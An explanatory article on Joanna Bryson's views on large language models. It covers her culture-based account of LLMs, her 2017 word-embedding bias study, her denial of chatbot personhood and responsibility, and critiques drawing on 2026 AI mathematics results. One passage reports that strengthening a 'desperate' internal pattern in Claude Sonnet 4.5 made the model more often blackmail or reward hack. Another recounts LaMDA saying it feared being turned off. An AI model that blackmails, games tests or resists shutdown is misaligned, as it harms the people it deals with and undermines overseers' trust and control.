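# Joanna Bryson on large language models, ChatGPT and generative-AI hype

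## Who Joanna Bryson is and what she has said since 2022

Joanna Bryson (born 1965) is an American-born British researcher on natural and artificial intelligence. Since February 2020 she has been Professor of Ethics and Technology at the Hertie School, a private university of public policy in Berlin. She often comments on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. She thinks that companies make these products out of existing human culture, that no chatbot is a person or can bear responsibility, and that the dangers come from the people and firms who build and use them. She had worked out most of this position in her writing about robots before ChatGPT existed.

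### Training and career

Bryson came to AI through an interest in animals. In an interview for the Carnegie Council's *Is AI Just an Artifact?* (2024), she said she had wanted to understand intelligence in general and turned to other species because people are so defensive about their own. She took a degree in behavioural science at the University of Chicago in 1986 and worked for five years as a programmer for trading firms in the city. She then earned a master's degree in AI from Edinburgh in 1992 and a doctorate in computer science from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2001, on how to build complex agents out of modules. She also has a research degree in psychology from Edinburgh. After a year in a Harvard primate laboratory, she joined the computer science department at the University of Bath in 2002, where she founded the AI research group and stayed until she moved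 to Berlin. She told the interviewer that American jobs in AI at the time were mostly in weapons or pharmaceuticals, while British departments still treated the subject as a science.

Her interest in ethics dates from MIT, where researchers in the 1990s were building a robot with human features to encourage people to interact with it. In *The Robot Uprising*, an episode of the podcast Imaginary Worlds (Molinsky), she described the robot as a torso, without even arms. According to the biography accompanying her conference keynote, *The Limits of Artificial Agency* (Bryson, 2026), her first ethics paper, from 1998, arose from the confusion she saw around anthropomorphised AI, that is, AI to which people attribute human qualities.

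Bryson has spent much of her time on policy work since 2010. Google appointed her to an eight-member advisory council on AI in December 2018 and dissolved the council in April 2019, a week after announcing it, amid protests over a conservative member. In 2020, Germany nominated her to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, where she co-chaired a committee on governance. She stepped back after about three years, complaining to the Carnegie Council that the steering committee had squashed anything resembling governance. She has also advised UNESCO and taken part in United Nations talks on AI and security. Among researchers, she is best known for a 2017 study with Aylin Caliskan and Arvind Narayanan of human-like bias in word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words based on the words that appear near them in text.

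### What a large language model is

An LLM is a program that predicts text. Its makers gather a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in a stretch of the text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over the whole collection, this lowers the sum of −log p(next token | all the tokens before it).

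Over billions of such corrections, the network learns grammar, facts, styles of argument and much else that helps with prediction. Jones (2026) explained in a public lecture at Gresham College in London that words with related meanings end up near one another in a space of many dimensions. A current model can take in the equivalent of hundreds of pages at once. To write, the program picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

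The result is a foundation model, which makes a poor chatbot. Given a question, it may well continue with five more questions, since many web pages are lists of questions. OpenAI, which released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, therefore trained a foundation model further. People first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model on them. People then ranked alternative answers from the model. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, a method that makes rewarded outputs more probable. The company put the finished model behind a web page, where it continues the text of the conversation so far.

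In the slides for her 2026 keynote, Bryson showed the same thing as layers: a foundation model derived from human culture at the bottom, then the "guardrails" that a company designs and trains, then a memory specific to the user, and finally the user. She described guardrails as additional context that suppresses bad outputs, which is imprecise. The standing instructions that a company places before a conversation are context, but reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. It also does more than suppress bad outputs, since it is a large part of why the model answers questions and carries out tasks at all. The imprecision does little harm to her account of responsibility, because a company does the work either way. It matters more for any claim about what models can do, because it makes the second stage of training seem only to restrict what the model learned in the first.

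### Her vocabulary

In *Generative AI use and human agency*, Bryson (2025) defined generative AI, which includes LLMs, as AI that learns patterns from data and can also create similar patterns. She gives search as an example of AI that is not generative.

Bryson defines intelligence as the capacity to respond to one's context by acting. She told the Carnegie Council that she chose this definition somewhat arbitrarily from those available, and that it is more than a century old and arose in the study of animals. It is so broad that even a thermostat meets it. On her 2026 slides, she counts every machine, and above all writing, as AI, which makes AI about 12,000 years old. She can therefore call an LLM intelligent while denying that it is a person, and without conceding anything about its consciousness or moral standing.

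In the moral argument, a moral agent is someone whom a society holds responsible for what they do, and a moral patient is someone whose interests the society's agents must consider. Most adults are both, while a baby or a parrot is only a patient. An artefact is something people design and make, so one can ask its makers why it is the way it is.

Bryson defines moral agents and patients by how a society treats them. By this definition, examining a chatbot's workings could never reveal a moral agent. A society would have to decide to treat the chatbot as one, and people could then argue about whether that decision was wise. Philosophers who think moral standing depends on a capacity to suffer will reject this definition, and much of the later disagreement with her starts here. Others share her worry about language. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that the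 better these systems mimic human language, the more people will see them as human-like, and that words such as "knows" and "believes" strengthen that tendency.

### Robots as property: the position before ChatGPT

Joanna Bryson and Philip Kime's 1998 paper *Just Another Artifact* opens with a workshop at Tufts University in March 1995. The philosopher Daniel Dennett chaired it, and the attendees included the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the sociologist Sherry Turkle. The group discussed a future in which machines made every critical decision and inevitably judged humanity not worth supporting. Bryson and Kime returned to such fears in *Just an Artifact* (2011). They attributed both the fear of robot conquest and the hope that AI will preserve human culture for ever to the same confusion about where ethics comes from and what it does in a society. They granted that AI brings threats, but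 wrote that these are not fundamentally different from the threats of other artefacts that people largely ignore, such as factories, advertising, weapons and political systems.

The best-known statement came in between, in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (Bryson, 2010), a chapter in a book on artificial companions. Bryson argued that nobody should describe robots as persons or give them legal or moral responsibility for their actions. She reasoned that responsibility stays with people because they own robots outright and determine their goals and behaviour, either directly or by specifying how the robots acquire their intelligence. She also argued that treating a robot as human further dehumanises real people and leads individuals and institutions to misdirect resources and blame.

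For LLMs, Bryson's argument depends mainly on the indirect route, since no programmer writes an LLM's answers line by line. A company chooses the data, the training and the rewards, but can still fail to foresee the output. Her argument still holds, because owners are commonly held responsible for property that surprises them, though "determine" is a strong word for what the company does.

"Slaves" in the title means that robots are property, so the owner answers for the robot and the robot has no claim on the owner. But real slaves were people whom others treated as property, and a reader who sees only the title pictures a person in chains, the image the chapter tries to dispel. The word also carries a history of atrocity that the argument does not need. Petersen, in the collection *Robot Ethics*, reported the philosophical objection that robots might one day matter ethically much as humans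 do, in which case using them for menial work would be a new form of slavery. He himself thinks it possible to create artificial people. Wichers (2024), in *Empathy.exe*, asked a more everyday question, whether anyone can treat a machine as a slave when it holds a conversation and seems to care. Bryson could fully accept this point about users' psychology, since it is one of her reasons for wanting machines that do not pose as companions.

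She answers the philosophical objection with a rule for designers. One of the 2026 slides repeats it with the date 2010: "We are obliged to build AI we are not obliged to." If a firm could make a robot with real claims on its owner, it ought to make a different robot. The same slide includes animals and badly designed AI, such as a system without backups, among the unique and vulnerable things that cannot know or carry out the law. So she does not rule out an artefact that people would owe some care, only one that is their equal. In *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, Bryson (2026) told a correspondent that no one can build an artefact that is a peer to a human. She also called the slaves chapter and *Just an Artifact* early work, which she and her co-authors had since "fleshed out much better".

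The third text is a piece of policy. In the autumn of 2010 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder of research, brought a group to a retreat in the New Forest to discuss the ethics of robots. Fourteen of them, Bryson included, put their names to the *Principles of Robotics* in April 2011. There are five:

- Robots are tools, and nobody should design them solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
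- Humans, not robots, are the responsible agents, and should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including privacy law.
- Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
- Robots are manufactured artefacts, whose makers should not use illusions of feeling to exploit vulnerable users.
- It should always be possible to find out who is legally responsible for a robot.

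The principles had no legal force. Bryson's biography describes them as the world's first national-level "soft policy" on AI ethics. The last four principles, with "robot" changed to "chatbot", are close to what she has argued since 2022.

### Chronology, 2022 to 2026

Bryson's curriculum vitae of June 2025 runs to more than seventy pages, most of them lists of talks and press appearances. Her subjects have moved with the products, from one engineer's belief in a conscious chatbot, through ChatGPT and European law, to the duties of users and the software agents that now act for them. The main items on LLMs, with later ones from her blog, *Adventures in Natural Intelligence*, and from event organisers, are:

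- **26 June 2022:** Bryson publishes "One Day, AI Will Seem as Human as Anyone. What Then?" in *Wired*, after a Google engineer called the company's chatbot LaMDA sentient.
- **5 September 2022:** She lectures online for the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, under the title "No one should trust AI".
- **27 January 2023:** The news outlet Euractiv releases a podcast interview, "What ChatGPT and the likes tell us about AI", eight weeks after ChatGPT's launch.
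- **24 February 2023:** The broadcaster Deutsche Welle quotes her at length on rules for ChatGPT.
- **10–13 April 2023:** She gives interviews to *The Wall Street Journal* on robot rights, to *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, and to the Gradient podcast.
- **2–3 June 2023:** She joins a panel in Leipzig on whether ChatGPT is paving the way for artificial general intelligence.
- **26 September 2023:** She records the Carnegie Council interview, which the council releases on 30 April 2024.
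- **12 October 2023:** Bryson speaks at the Cambridge Union for the motion that AI is an existential threat, a place on the affirmative side that her CV marks with an exclamation mark.
- **25 January 2024:** She dates the preprint of Bryson's *Human Experience and AI Regulation*, which she put online early because of a last-minute debate over the European Union's AI Act.
- **Spring 2024:** *European Buddhist Magazine* prints her "Getting Over (Artificial) Consciousness".
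- **February 2025:** Bryson posts twelve points on generative AI and who is accountable for its output; the first and the last are that you do not have to use it.
- **April 2025:** "Do We Collaborate With What We Design?", with Katie Evans and Scott Robbins, appears in *Topics in Cognitive Science*.
- **September 2025:** She writes a blog post on sentience, to which she now directs people who believe that they have, or are, an AI person.
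- **2025:** She speaks at a software conference in Copenhagen, and its organiser, GOTO, issues a related podcast on responsibility and governance.
- **May 2026:** Bryson posts her reply to the correspondent who wanted a technical protocol for recognising AI persons.
- **25–29 May 2026:** At a conference on autonomous agents in Paphos, Cyprus, Bryson gives the keynote on artificial agency, whose abstract deplores users who hand passwords and credit cards to unvalidated systems.
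- **25 September 2026:** She gives the talk in Max Planck Law's *How and Why Maintain Human Agency and Digital Sovereignty* (2026), on AI as an expression of capital and existing culture.

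## Why she says language models are made of human culture

In Bryson's account of LLMs, people write, a company gathers the writing, training extracts its regularities, and the product recombines them for a user. She explains this most fully in *Sense of sentience*, an open letter she posted in September 2025. She writes that a corporation "steals or buys" immense amounts of data and trains a foundation model to predict "the average thing to say next" in a given context. Guardrails and the customer's own history sit on top of the model, as in her 2026 slides. The customer gets a small interface onto "an animated version of a giant library of human culture", and millions of other people have interfaces onto the same library.

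In the Euractiv podcast of January 2023, she compared ChatGPT with a search engine. According to a summary by her employer, the Hertie School, she said that it used similar technology with comparable reliability and that it "synthesises a lot of the work we've seen before". The comparison was good advice for a new user, who would expect some useless results and check the rest, but as a description it omits an important difference. A search engine points to a document that somebody wrote and the reader can open, whereas an LLM composes a passage that may match no document. By February 2025 Bryson was making this distinction herself. In a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, she wrote that a judge cannot base a decision on "an approximation of previous cases" and needs a system that retrieves real ones.

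In September 2023 she told the Carnegie Council why the method works: "A word means how it is used." She traced the idea to philosophy, probably to Wittgenstein, and said that web search and LLMs had now proved it. In Popular Science's *Language is training artificial intelligence to replicate human bias*, she had explained it with word counts. Counting how often "leash" occurs near "cat", "dog" and "justice" gives part of a description of each of those words. With enough such counts, a program can place "cat" closer to "dog" than to "justice" without any experience of cats. "Proved" is too strong, since a philosopher can accept that patterns of use carry much of a word's meaning and still think that meaning also requires contact with things.

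Bryson gave the same account in the abstract of her 25 September 2026 talk, on the Max Planck Law website, but added capital to it. She wrote that generative and more conventional AI "express capital and existing human culture, not personality".

### The 2017 study of word embeddings

The evidence behind this view predates chatbots. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016), a draft by Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, opens by explaining to readers astonished by AI that it has progressed because machine learning captures knowledge that people had discovered and passed on. The published version appeared in *Science* the next year, without "necessarily" in the title. Bryson (2016) later added to her blog post on the draft that she and her coauthors were slightly mortified by parts of it after peer review.

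For their published study, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan used a ready-made set of word embeddings called GloVe. Its makers had computed it from a web crawl of 840 billion tokens, 2.2 million of them distinct. Each distinct token has a list of 300 numbers, derived from counts of the other words within a ten-word window. One can treat each list as an arrow in 300-dimensional space and compare two words by the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

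The authors modelled their test on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how fast people sort words. Most people are quicker when flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairing is reversed. Caliskan and colleagues replaced reaction time with the cosine. They took their word lists from the psychological studies, so they could not choose words to suit the result. For the opening test they had four lists of 25 words each:

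- **Flowers**, such as aster, clover, rose and tulip.
- **Insects**, such as ant, flea, wasp and cockroach.
- **Pleasant words**, such as caress, freedom, health and love.
- **Unpleasant words**, such as abuse, crash, filth and murder.

With *A* for the pleasant words and *B* for the unpleasant ones, each flower or insect word *w* receives an association score:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

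A positive score means that the word lies closer to the pleasant words. The effect size then compares the flowers, *X*, with the insects, *Y*:

d = (mean score in X − mean score in Y) ÷ standard deviation of the scores in X and Y together

In an invented example with two flowers and two insects, one flower has an average cosine of 0.35 with the pleasant words and 0.15 with the unpleasant ones, so its score is 0.20. The other flower scores 0.10, and the insects score −0.10 and −0.20. The flowers' mean is 0.15 and the insects' is −0.15, a difference of 0.30. The sample standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.18, so the effect size is about 1.6. The measure cannot exceed 2, so this is a nearly complete separation of the two groups.

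To rule out chance, the researchers checked how often randomly dividing the same words into two equal groups would give a larger difference. Four words can be divided in only six ways, too few to rule out chance with much confidence, while fifty words can be divided in more than a hundred trillion ways.

On the real lists the effect size for flowers and insects was 1.50, and a random division would beat it less than once in ten million times. The original experiment, with 32 people, had found 1.35. The other comparisons came out the same way:

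| Words compared | Attributes | Effect size in people | Effect size in the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European-American, African-American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 |
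| Science, arts | Male, female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Mental, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

The authors warned against comparing the two columns of numbers directly, because the "subjects" in the embedding are words. They also tested names from a field experiment in which economists had sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Applicants with European-American names were 50 per cent more likely to get an interview. The European-American names were also closer to the pleasant words in the embedding, with an effect size of 1.50 on one list of pleasant and unpleasant words and 1.28 on another.

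Bryson and her co-authors also compared the embedding with facts. For 50 occupations, they measured how much closer the occupation's name lay to female words than to male ones, and compared this with the percentage of women in that job in 2015 US labour statistics. The correlation was 0.90. For first names that both sexes use, the correlation with 1990 census figures was 0.84. The same word statistics therefore contain prejudice, harmless preferences and facts about who does what, and these can't be told apart from the numbers alone.

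### What the study leaves open about chatbots

The study is strong evidence for the middle of Bryson's argument. Nobody programmed GloVe to prefer flowers or to link women with nursing, so these associations must have come from the text. Its weaknesses are statistical. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) criticises studies of this kind for using small word lists and often lacking neutral control words. Caliskan and colleagues do use only eight words a side in several comparisons. This objection affects how precisely researchers can measure a particular bias more than it affects whether text contains such associations.

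The study's findings about GloVe do not establish how chatbots behave. GloVe gives each word a single representation, so "bank" has the same one in a sentence about rivers as in a sentence about loans. An LLM computes a word's representation from the whole passage. It also writes sentences, and its makers train it further to avoid offensive ones. Caliskan and colleagues predicted that a system able to understand and produce language would learn historic associations in the process, and they recommended spelling out acceptable behaviour. But the later training also affects whether a finished chatbot acts on an association from its training text, so one has to test the chatbot to find out.

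The study also does not establish any limit on what a system can do with what it has learned. Bryson could be entirely right about where the material comes from, and a model could still produce something no one had written.

### Averages and the 80th percentile

In the September 2023 interview, Bryson told the Carnegie Council that cultures keep discovering new things and that mining existing language will not turn up many of them, though some LLM experts still expected the models to know more than there is on the internet. She said performance seemed to reach about the 80th percentile, which she called amazing because it could raise a lot of people to that level. But she said it would not reach even the peak of normal human work, because generative AI is "an averaging of all of these people". She had been harsher that May, in a blog post whose title called generative AI a magic 8 ball, the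 toy that gives stock answers to any question. She wrote that LLMs "are and will always be by nature" such toys, and that they produce sensible text only when the prompt supplies enough context or the question is very common.

She gave no source for the 80th percentile and did not say which task or group of people she meant. The figure also fits poorly with her explanation, because an average of people should land near the middle. An average can beat most individuals when their errors cancel out, as with a crowd's guesses at the weight of an ox, but that is a special case, and she did not argue that it applied here.

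An LLM learns how likely each possible next word is, so the larger mistake is to treat its predictions as averages. Suppose half of all writers answer a question with "2" and the other half with "10". A program that had to name one number and was trained to minimize its squared error would learn to answer "6", which nobody wrote. An LLM is instead trained to minimize −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. It therefore does best by giving "2" and "10" a probability of one half each, and when it writes, it picks one of them. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues write in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) that such models estimate a probability distribution over long sequences of words.

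The probabilities also depend on all the text that came before. To predict the next move in the record of a game between chess masters, a model has to predict what a master would play, not what an average player would. Farrell's *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* describes this as role play, an idea from Shanahan and two co-authors. A model starts with many possible characters, and the conversation narrows them down.

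Averaging is a much better description of the 2017 embeddings. The draft of that study compared the method to measuring the average strength of an association across everyone who had written the text, without showing how those people differed. Bryson may have taken the idea from there, though she has not said so. The idea still partly applies. Farrell and colleagues argued that a model will be most accurate in situations that are common in its data and least accurate in rare or new ones, and that this could make culture more uniform. For example, a user who asks for a wedding speech without describing the couple will probably get a very ordinary one.

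### What training on checkable tasks adds

Companies now train these models with reinforcement learning as well as prediction. The reward can come from human preferences, as it did for the first ChatGPT, or from an automatic check. With an automatic check, the model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a computer can verify, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests or proving a theorem formally. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more probable.

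Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a model solves a certain kind of problem once in a hundred attempts. Training it on that success and others like it might raise the rate to one in three. The model then begins to solve harder problems once in a hundred attempts, and the process can start again. No person wrote the successful attempts, and the original text did not show which ones would work, so the checker's verdicts add new information. People still supplied the starting text, most of the problems and the checker's rules, so the product remains an artefact built on human culture, but its abilities are not necessarily limited to those of the people whose writing went into it.

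The method works best where answers can be checked easily and reliably, which is why it suits mathematics and programming. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a similar reason for AI companies' interest in mathematics. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), he said people were realising that general intelligence depends on combining the insights of machine learning with mathematical precision. Computers cannot check a eulogy or the fairness of a judgment in the same way, and Bryson's picture of a model drawing on what people have already said remains more accurate for such tasks.

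### The mathematics of 2026

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Quanta Magazine called the result the first historically significant proof from an AI model, and said it was innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Human mathematicians improved on it within weeks. Aaronson reported in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that by August an OpenAI model had solved ten more significant open problems.

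Then, on 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Subhash Khot's conjecture concerns puzzles made of many constraints, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. In some of these puzzles nearly all the constraints can be satisfied together, and in others hardly any can. The conjecture is that even telling these two kinds apart is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. It follows that, for many practical optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is also NP-hard.

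Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. Three other computer scientists had heard rumours of the AI proof and hurried out a milestone result, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). The OpenAI proof comes with a version that the proof checker Lean has verified. Moshkovitz told Aaronson that it invents a completely new code (a way of writing information with built-in redundancy, a standard ingredient in such proofs), which was neither of the kinds she knew, but "some alien craziness". She also found the paper horribly written, with irrelevant citations, and impossible to read without AI help. A single percentile cannot describe the ability of a system that surpasses every specialist in its construction but explains it too badly to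 pass a student essay.

Another result in the release is even harder to explain as averaging. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could carry out any operation efficiently if it had the right ordinary function to consult. Most experts expected the answer to be no, so an average of existing opinion would have been no too, but the AI proved that the answer is yes.

These results refute Bryson's claim as a general limit, because they show that generative AI can exceed the best human work and find things that were not in the text it learned from. The proofs may recombine existing human mathematics, as Moshkovitz's complaint about name-dropping suggests, but human mathematicians also build on what they have read. If that counts as recombination, then recombination doesn't limit discovery. Her estimate may have been fair as a rough impression of what chatbots could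 do with everyday writing in September 2023, but she was wrong to treat it as a fixed consequence of what such systems are.

Bryson does not appear to have revised the claim. In her letter of September 2025, she still writes of the average thing to say next, and of "some kind of average of some society's culture". The abstract for her talk a year later, after the Erdős counterexample but before the October release, opens with the concession that AI "promises to accelerate human progress", but does not mention averages or percentiles.

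### Culture as a technology

Other scholars describe LLMs in similar terms. The political scientist Henry Farrell, psychologist Alison Gopnik, statistician Cosma Shalizi and sociologist James Evans argued in *Science* in March 2025 that large models are a new cultural and social technology, comparable to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, rather than intelligent agents in the making. A market price compresses what many buyers and sellers know into one number, and a model similarly compresses a huge body of text, losing detail in the process. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

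Farrell and colleagues agree with Bryson about where the models' material comes from, but they expected more from it. They thought models might find patterns that no individual could see, and that several models with different perspectives could help science by debating one another. In *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2026) stayed closer to Bryson's comparison with a search engine, calling generative AI "information retrieval and synthesis". Shalizi added that it works by formula, that human culture is pretty formulaic too, and that this is fine. This view keeps what is right in Bryson's account without her limit on what models can do, since people have always made new things out of old formulas.

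In Farrell's summary, Gopnik and her colleagues argue for a narrower limit. They hold that LLMs cannot innovate much because they learn from text and have no direct contact with the world, whereas children experiment and discover what causes what. The mathematics done in 2026 is evidence against any broad version of this claim, but it does not settle the question for experimental science, because a proof checker can detect a model's errors without a physical experiment, while a chemist or biologist usually has to run one.

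## Why she denies that a chatbot is a person or a responsible agent

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He was testing it for prejudice, including prejudice about religion, and took a personal interest in its answers about religion. The Prindle Institute (2022), an ethics centre at DePauw University, quoted his recollection that "one day it told me it had a soul". LaMDA also produced statements that it was sometimes lonely, feared being turned off and wanted to study with the Dalai Lama. Lemoine thought Google should seek its consent before experimenting on it. According to Philosophy Now's *AI and Human Interaction*, he invited a lawyer to his home after LaMDA generated a request for one. Google rejected his claims and fired him.

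Lemoine had called LaMDA sentient, conscious and a person. Philosophy Now treats these as separate claims with different moral implications. Roughly, a sentient being can feel pleasure or pain, a conscious one has experiences of some kind, and a person has a standing that others must respect. Bryson's reply in *Wired* on 26 June, "One Day, AI Will Seem as Human as Anyone. What Then?", was mainly about personhood. She expected the obvious signs that AI isn't human to disappear, and she warned readers against both dismissing what AI can do and embracing machines as people. According to the summary in Hertie School's *Joanna Bryson writes about the future of AI in Wired*, she wanted algorithms to be transparent enough for people to see that such programs are intelligent but not human.

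On one of her 2026 slides, Bryson still quotes her essay's warning that if even expert engineers can fool themselves into seeing a moral patient in a "stochastic parrot", people cannot protect themselves from "negligent or malevolent products". The linguist Emily Bender coined "stochastic parrot" for a program that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Bryson's scepticism did not depend on LaMDA performing badly, so the great improvement in chatbots since 2022 does not count against it.

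### The steps of the argument

She gave most of her reasoning to the Carnegie Council in September 2023. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. Intelligence does not make something a moral agent.
2. People respond to language as a sign of a person, so a fluent program will seem to be one.
3. Societies hold people responsible through penalties, which work because people do not want to be isolated or to lose face or money.
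4. A model can produce the sentence "I don't like to be alone", but isolation is not aversive to it, meaning that it has no drive to avoid being alone.
5. Responsibility for what a model does therefore stays with people and organisations.

On Bryson's definition, intelligence is not enough to make something responsible, since even a thermostat is intelligent and nobody blames thermostats. She gave a better example in *Science AMA Series*, a question-and-answer session on Reddit in January 2017. People were too eager to think they owed human obligations to a robot because of its human shape, she wrote, although smartphones were smarter than most robots. Weil (2023) made a similar point in *You Are Not a Parrot*, a feature for *New York Magazine*, by saying that nobody becomes more "giraffelike" by getting taller. Bryson's employer has credited her with that line, but in the article it is outside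 the quotation marks, just after a sentence that Weil does quote from the *Wired* essay, so the wording, at least, is Weil's.

In her 2026 slides, Bryson treats some abilities as relevant to responsibility but not enough for it. She asks whether something can know and carry out the law, and also whether it is "unique and vulnerable". Most people and many corporations meet both conditions. An intelligent legal system could know the law, but she groups it with shell companies, which have nothing to lose. This is an answer to the possible objection that thermostats and phones are the wrong comparison because current models can do much of what makes adults responsible, namely planning, giving reasons and understanding rules.

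There is good evidence that language makes people see a person. Bryson told the Carnegie Council that newborns attend more to people who speak like their mothers. *Large language models for promoting physical activity*, a review of research on chatbots as exercise coaches, describes several studies in which users said the program felt like a human coach, or called it "he" or "she". Knowing how this impression arises may not do much to prevent it. *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (Agüera y Arcas, 2022) quotes the psychologist Michael Graziano, who says that the brains of a ventriloquist's audience automatically build a model of what the puppet is attending to, and that nobody can choose to stop this.

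This is a problem for transparency, Bryson's usual remedy. Her slides report a 2024 pilot study of a humanoid robot that she was involved in. People who got an explanation of the robot understood it better and thought it less autonomous, but they saw it as no less human-like. She called this result possible good news, and it fits what she wants. She told the Carnegie Council that people fall in love with characters in novels while knowing they are invented, and could enjoy AI in the same way if they knew it was an extension of a corporation.

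### Can isolation hurt a chatbot?

Bryson told the Carnegie Council that solitary confinement is a recognised form of torture and that the dread of being cut off is part of what makes prison a punishment. Guppies, dogs and sheep will also do almost anything to stay with their group. People have metabolic and motivational systems as well as the parts of the brain that learn language, and she said nobody was going to build this aversion to isolation into a robot in the same way. A developer could only "mine" a sentence about not liking to be alone from what people have written.

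She offered no test of this on a language model, but the way Google trained LaMDA supports her. Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google Research, explains that people labelled sample answers by whether they were sensible and specific. Asked for its favourite island, LaMDA got positive feedback for "That's a tough one–I'd have to say Hawaii" and negative feedback for "I don't know". It had never been to an island, so people were rewarding it for expressing a taste whether or not it had one. Agüera y Arcas calls the result bullshit and says it is what the developers had requested. The same training could easily produce a statement that LaMDA sometimes felt lonely.

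He also points out that brains run continuously, while a language model runs only during its turns in a conversation. LaMDA was not computing anything between messages, so it could not have spent that time missing company. This is a stronger reason to doubt LaMDA's loneliness than Bryson's general remark about bodies, although it has less bearing on a fear of being turned off.

There is also evidence on the other side. According to *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI*, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, found 171 "emotion vectors" in Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are patterns in the model's internal numbers that correspond to emotions and influence its behaviour. When researchers strengthened the pattern for "desperate", the model more often used blackmail or reward hacking, which is exploiting a flaw in a test to get a high score. An emotion word in a model's output can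 therefore correspond to something inside the model that changes what it does. In principle, a state of this kind could make a model avoid being alone. The experiment does not show that any model has such a state, or that the model feels anything.

Bryson is probably right that LaMDA was not lonely, but she assumes rather than shows that no artefact will find isolation aversive. Her own rule that people are obliged to build only AI to which they have no obligations is also hard to reconcile with a flat denial that such an artefact is possible, because there would be little point in forbidding something that nobody could make.

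### Why responsibility does not depend on suffering

Her conclusion about responsibility holds even if she is wrong about isolation. A dog suffers when its owner leaves it alone, and people can train it with rewards and penalties, but the owner is responsible when it bites a neighbour. The dog's ability to suffer from isolation is a reason to treat it well, but does not make it a moral agent. If a chatbot turned out to suffer too, people might owe it some care, and its maker could still be responsible for everything it did.

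Corporations show that suffering isn't necessary either. A company has no feelings, but a court can fine it, and the people who run it will usually change what it does to avoid another fine. A penalty requires an identifiable target that has something to lose and can change its conduct. The penalty doesn't have to work every time, since people who care nothing for their reputation are still responsible for their crimes.

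A chatbot is a poor target for punishment, whether or not it is conscious. The philosopher Daniel Dennett told Weil that artificial people will always have less at stake than real ones because they are "sort of immortal". A company can copy a model and restore it from a backup. In her 2026 slides, Bryson contrasts real parrots, which are "countable, discrete, and intrinsically concerned with social status", with a chatbot "friend", which is one foundation model with the same guardrails, multiplied by two billion users. A court that wanted to isolate a chatbot would first have to decide whether to punish a single conversation, one user's version or the model that serves everybody. The developer could change the model's behaviour by retraining it, but that would be more like repairing a faulty product than punishing a member of society.

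In the slides she also defines responsibility as something that the moral agents of a society assign to one another to uphold that society, and which implies that they are peers. This definition doesn't mention pain. It is a better foundation than the argument from isolation, because new findings about how models work internally cannot undermine it. But it doesn't settle whom a society should accept as a peer, which people disagree about.

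David Gunkel, a professor of communication technology who wrote *Robot Rights* (2018), is one of them. Weil asked him why people should not treat AI as property and make its owner responsible. He answered that this leads to the territory "that we call 'slavery'". In his account, Roman slaves were property except when they engaged in commerce. They then counted as legal persons, and their owners were not responsible. He said some legal scholars now propose the same arrangement for AI.

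Gunkel's example shows that owners are not automatically responsible for what they own, since the law can provide otherwise. This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks that calling a robot property settles who is responsible for it. The example also shows why Bryson worries about shell companies, because a trading robot with the status of a Roman slave would protect its owner much as a shell company does. Robot rights are a harder problem for her. If moral patients are whatever a society's agents take responsibility for, a society that gave robots rights would make them moral patients. Bryson could call that decision harmful, but by her own definition she could not call it factually wrong.

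Lemoine, too, makes an argument that does not depend on LaMDA being sentient. He told Weil that because people cannot tell the difference, they will get used to treating things that seem like people as if they were not people. Bryson fears that calling machines people will make it easier to neglect real people. Both are predicting how people's habits will change, and a company could avoid much of either danger by not making its chatbot seem like a person.

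### Whether models understand is another matter

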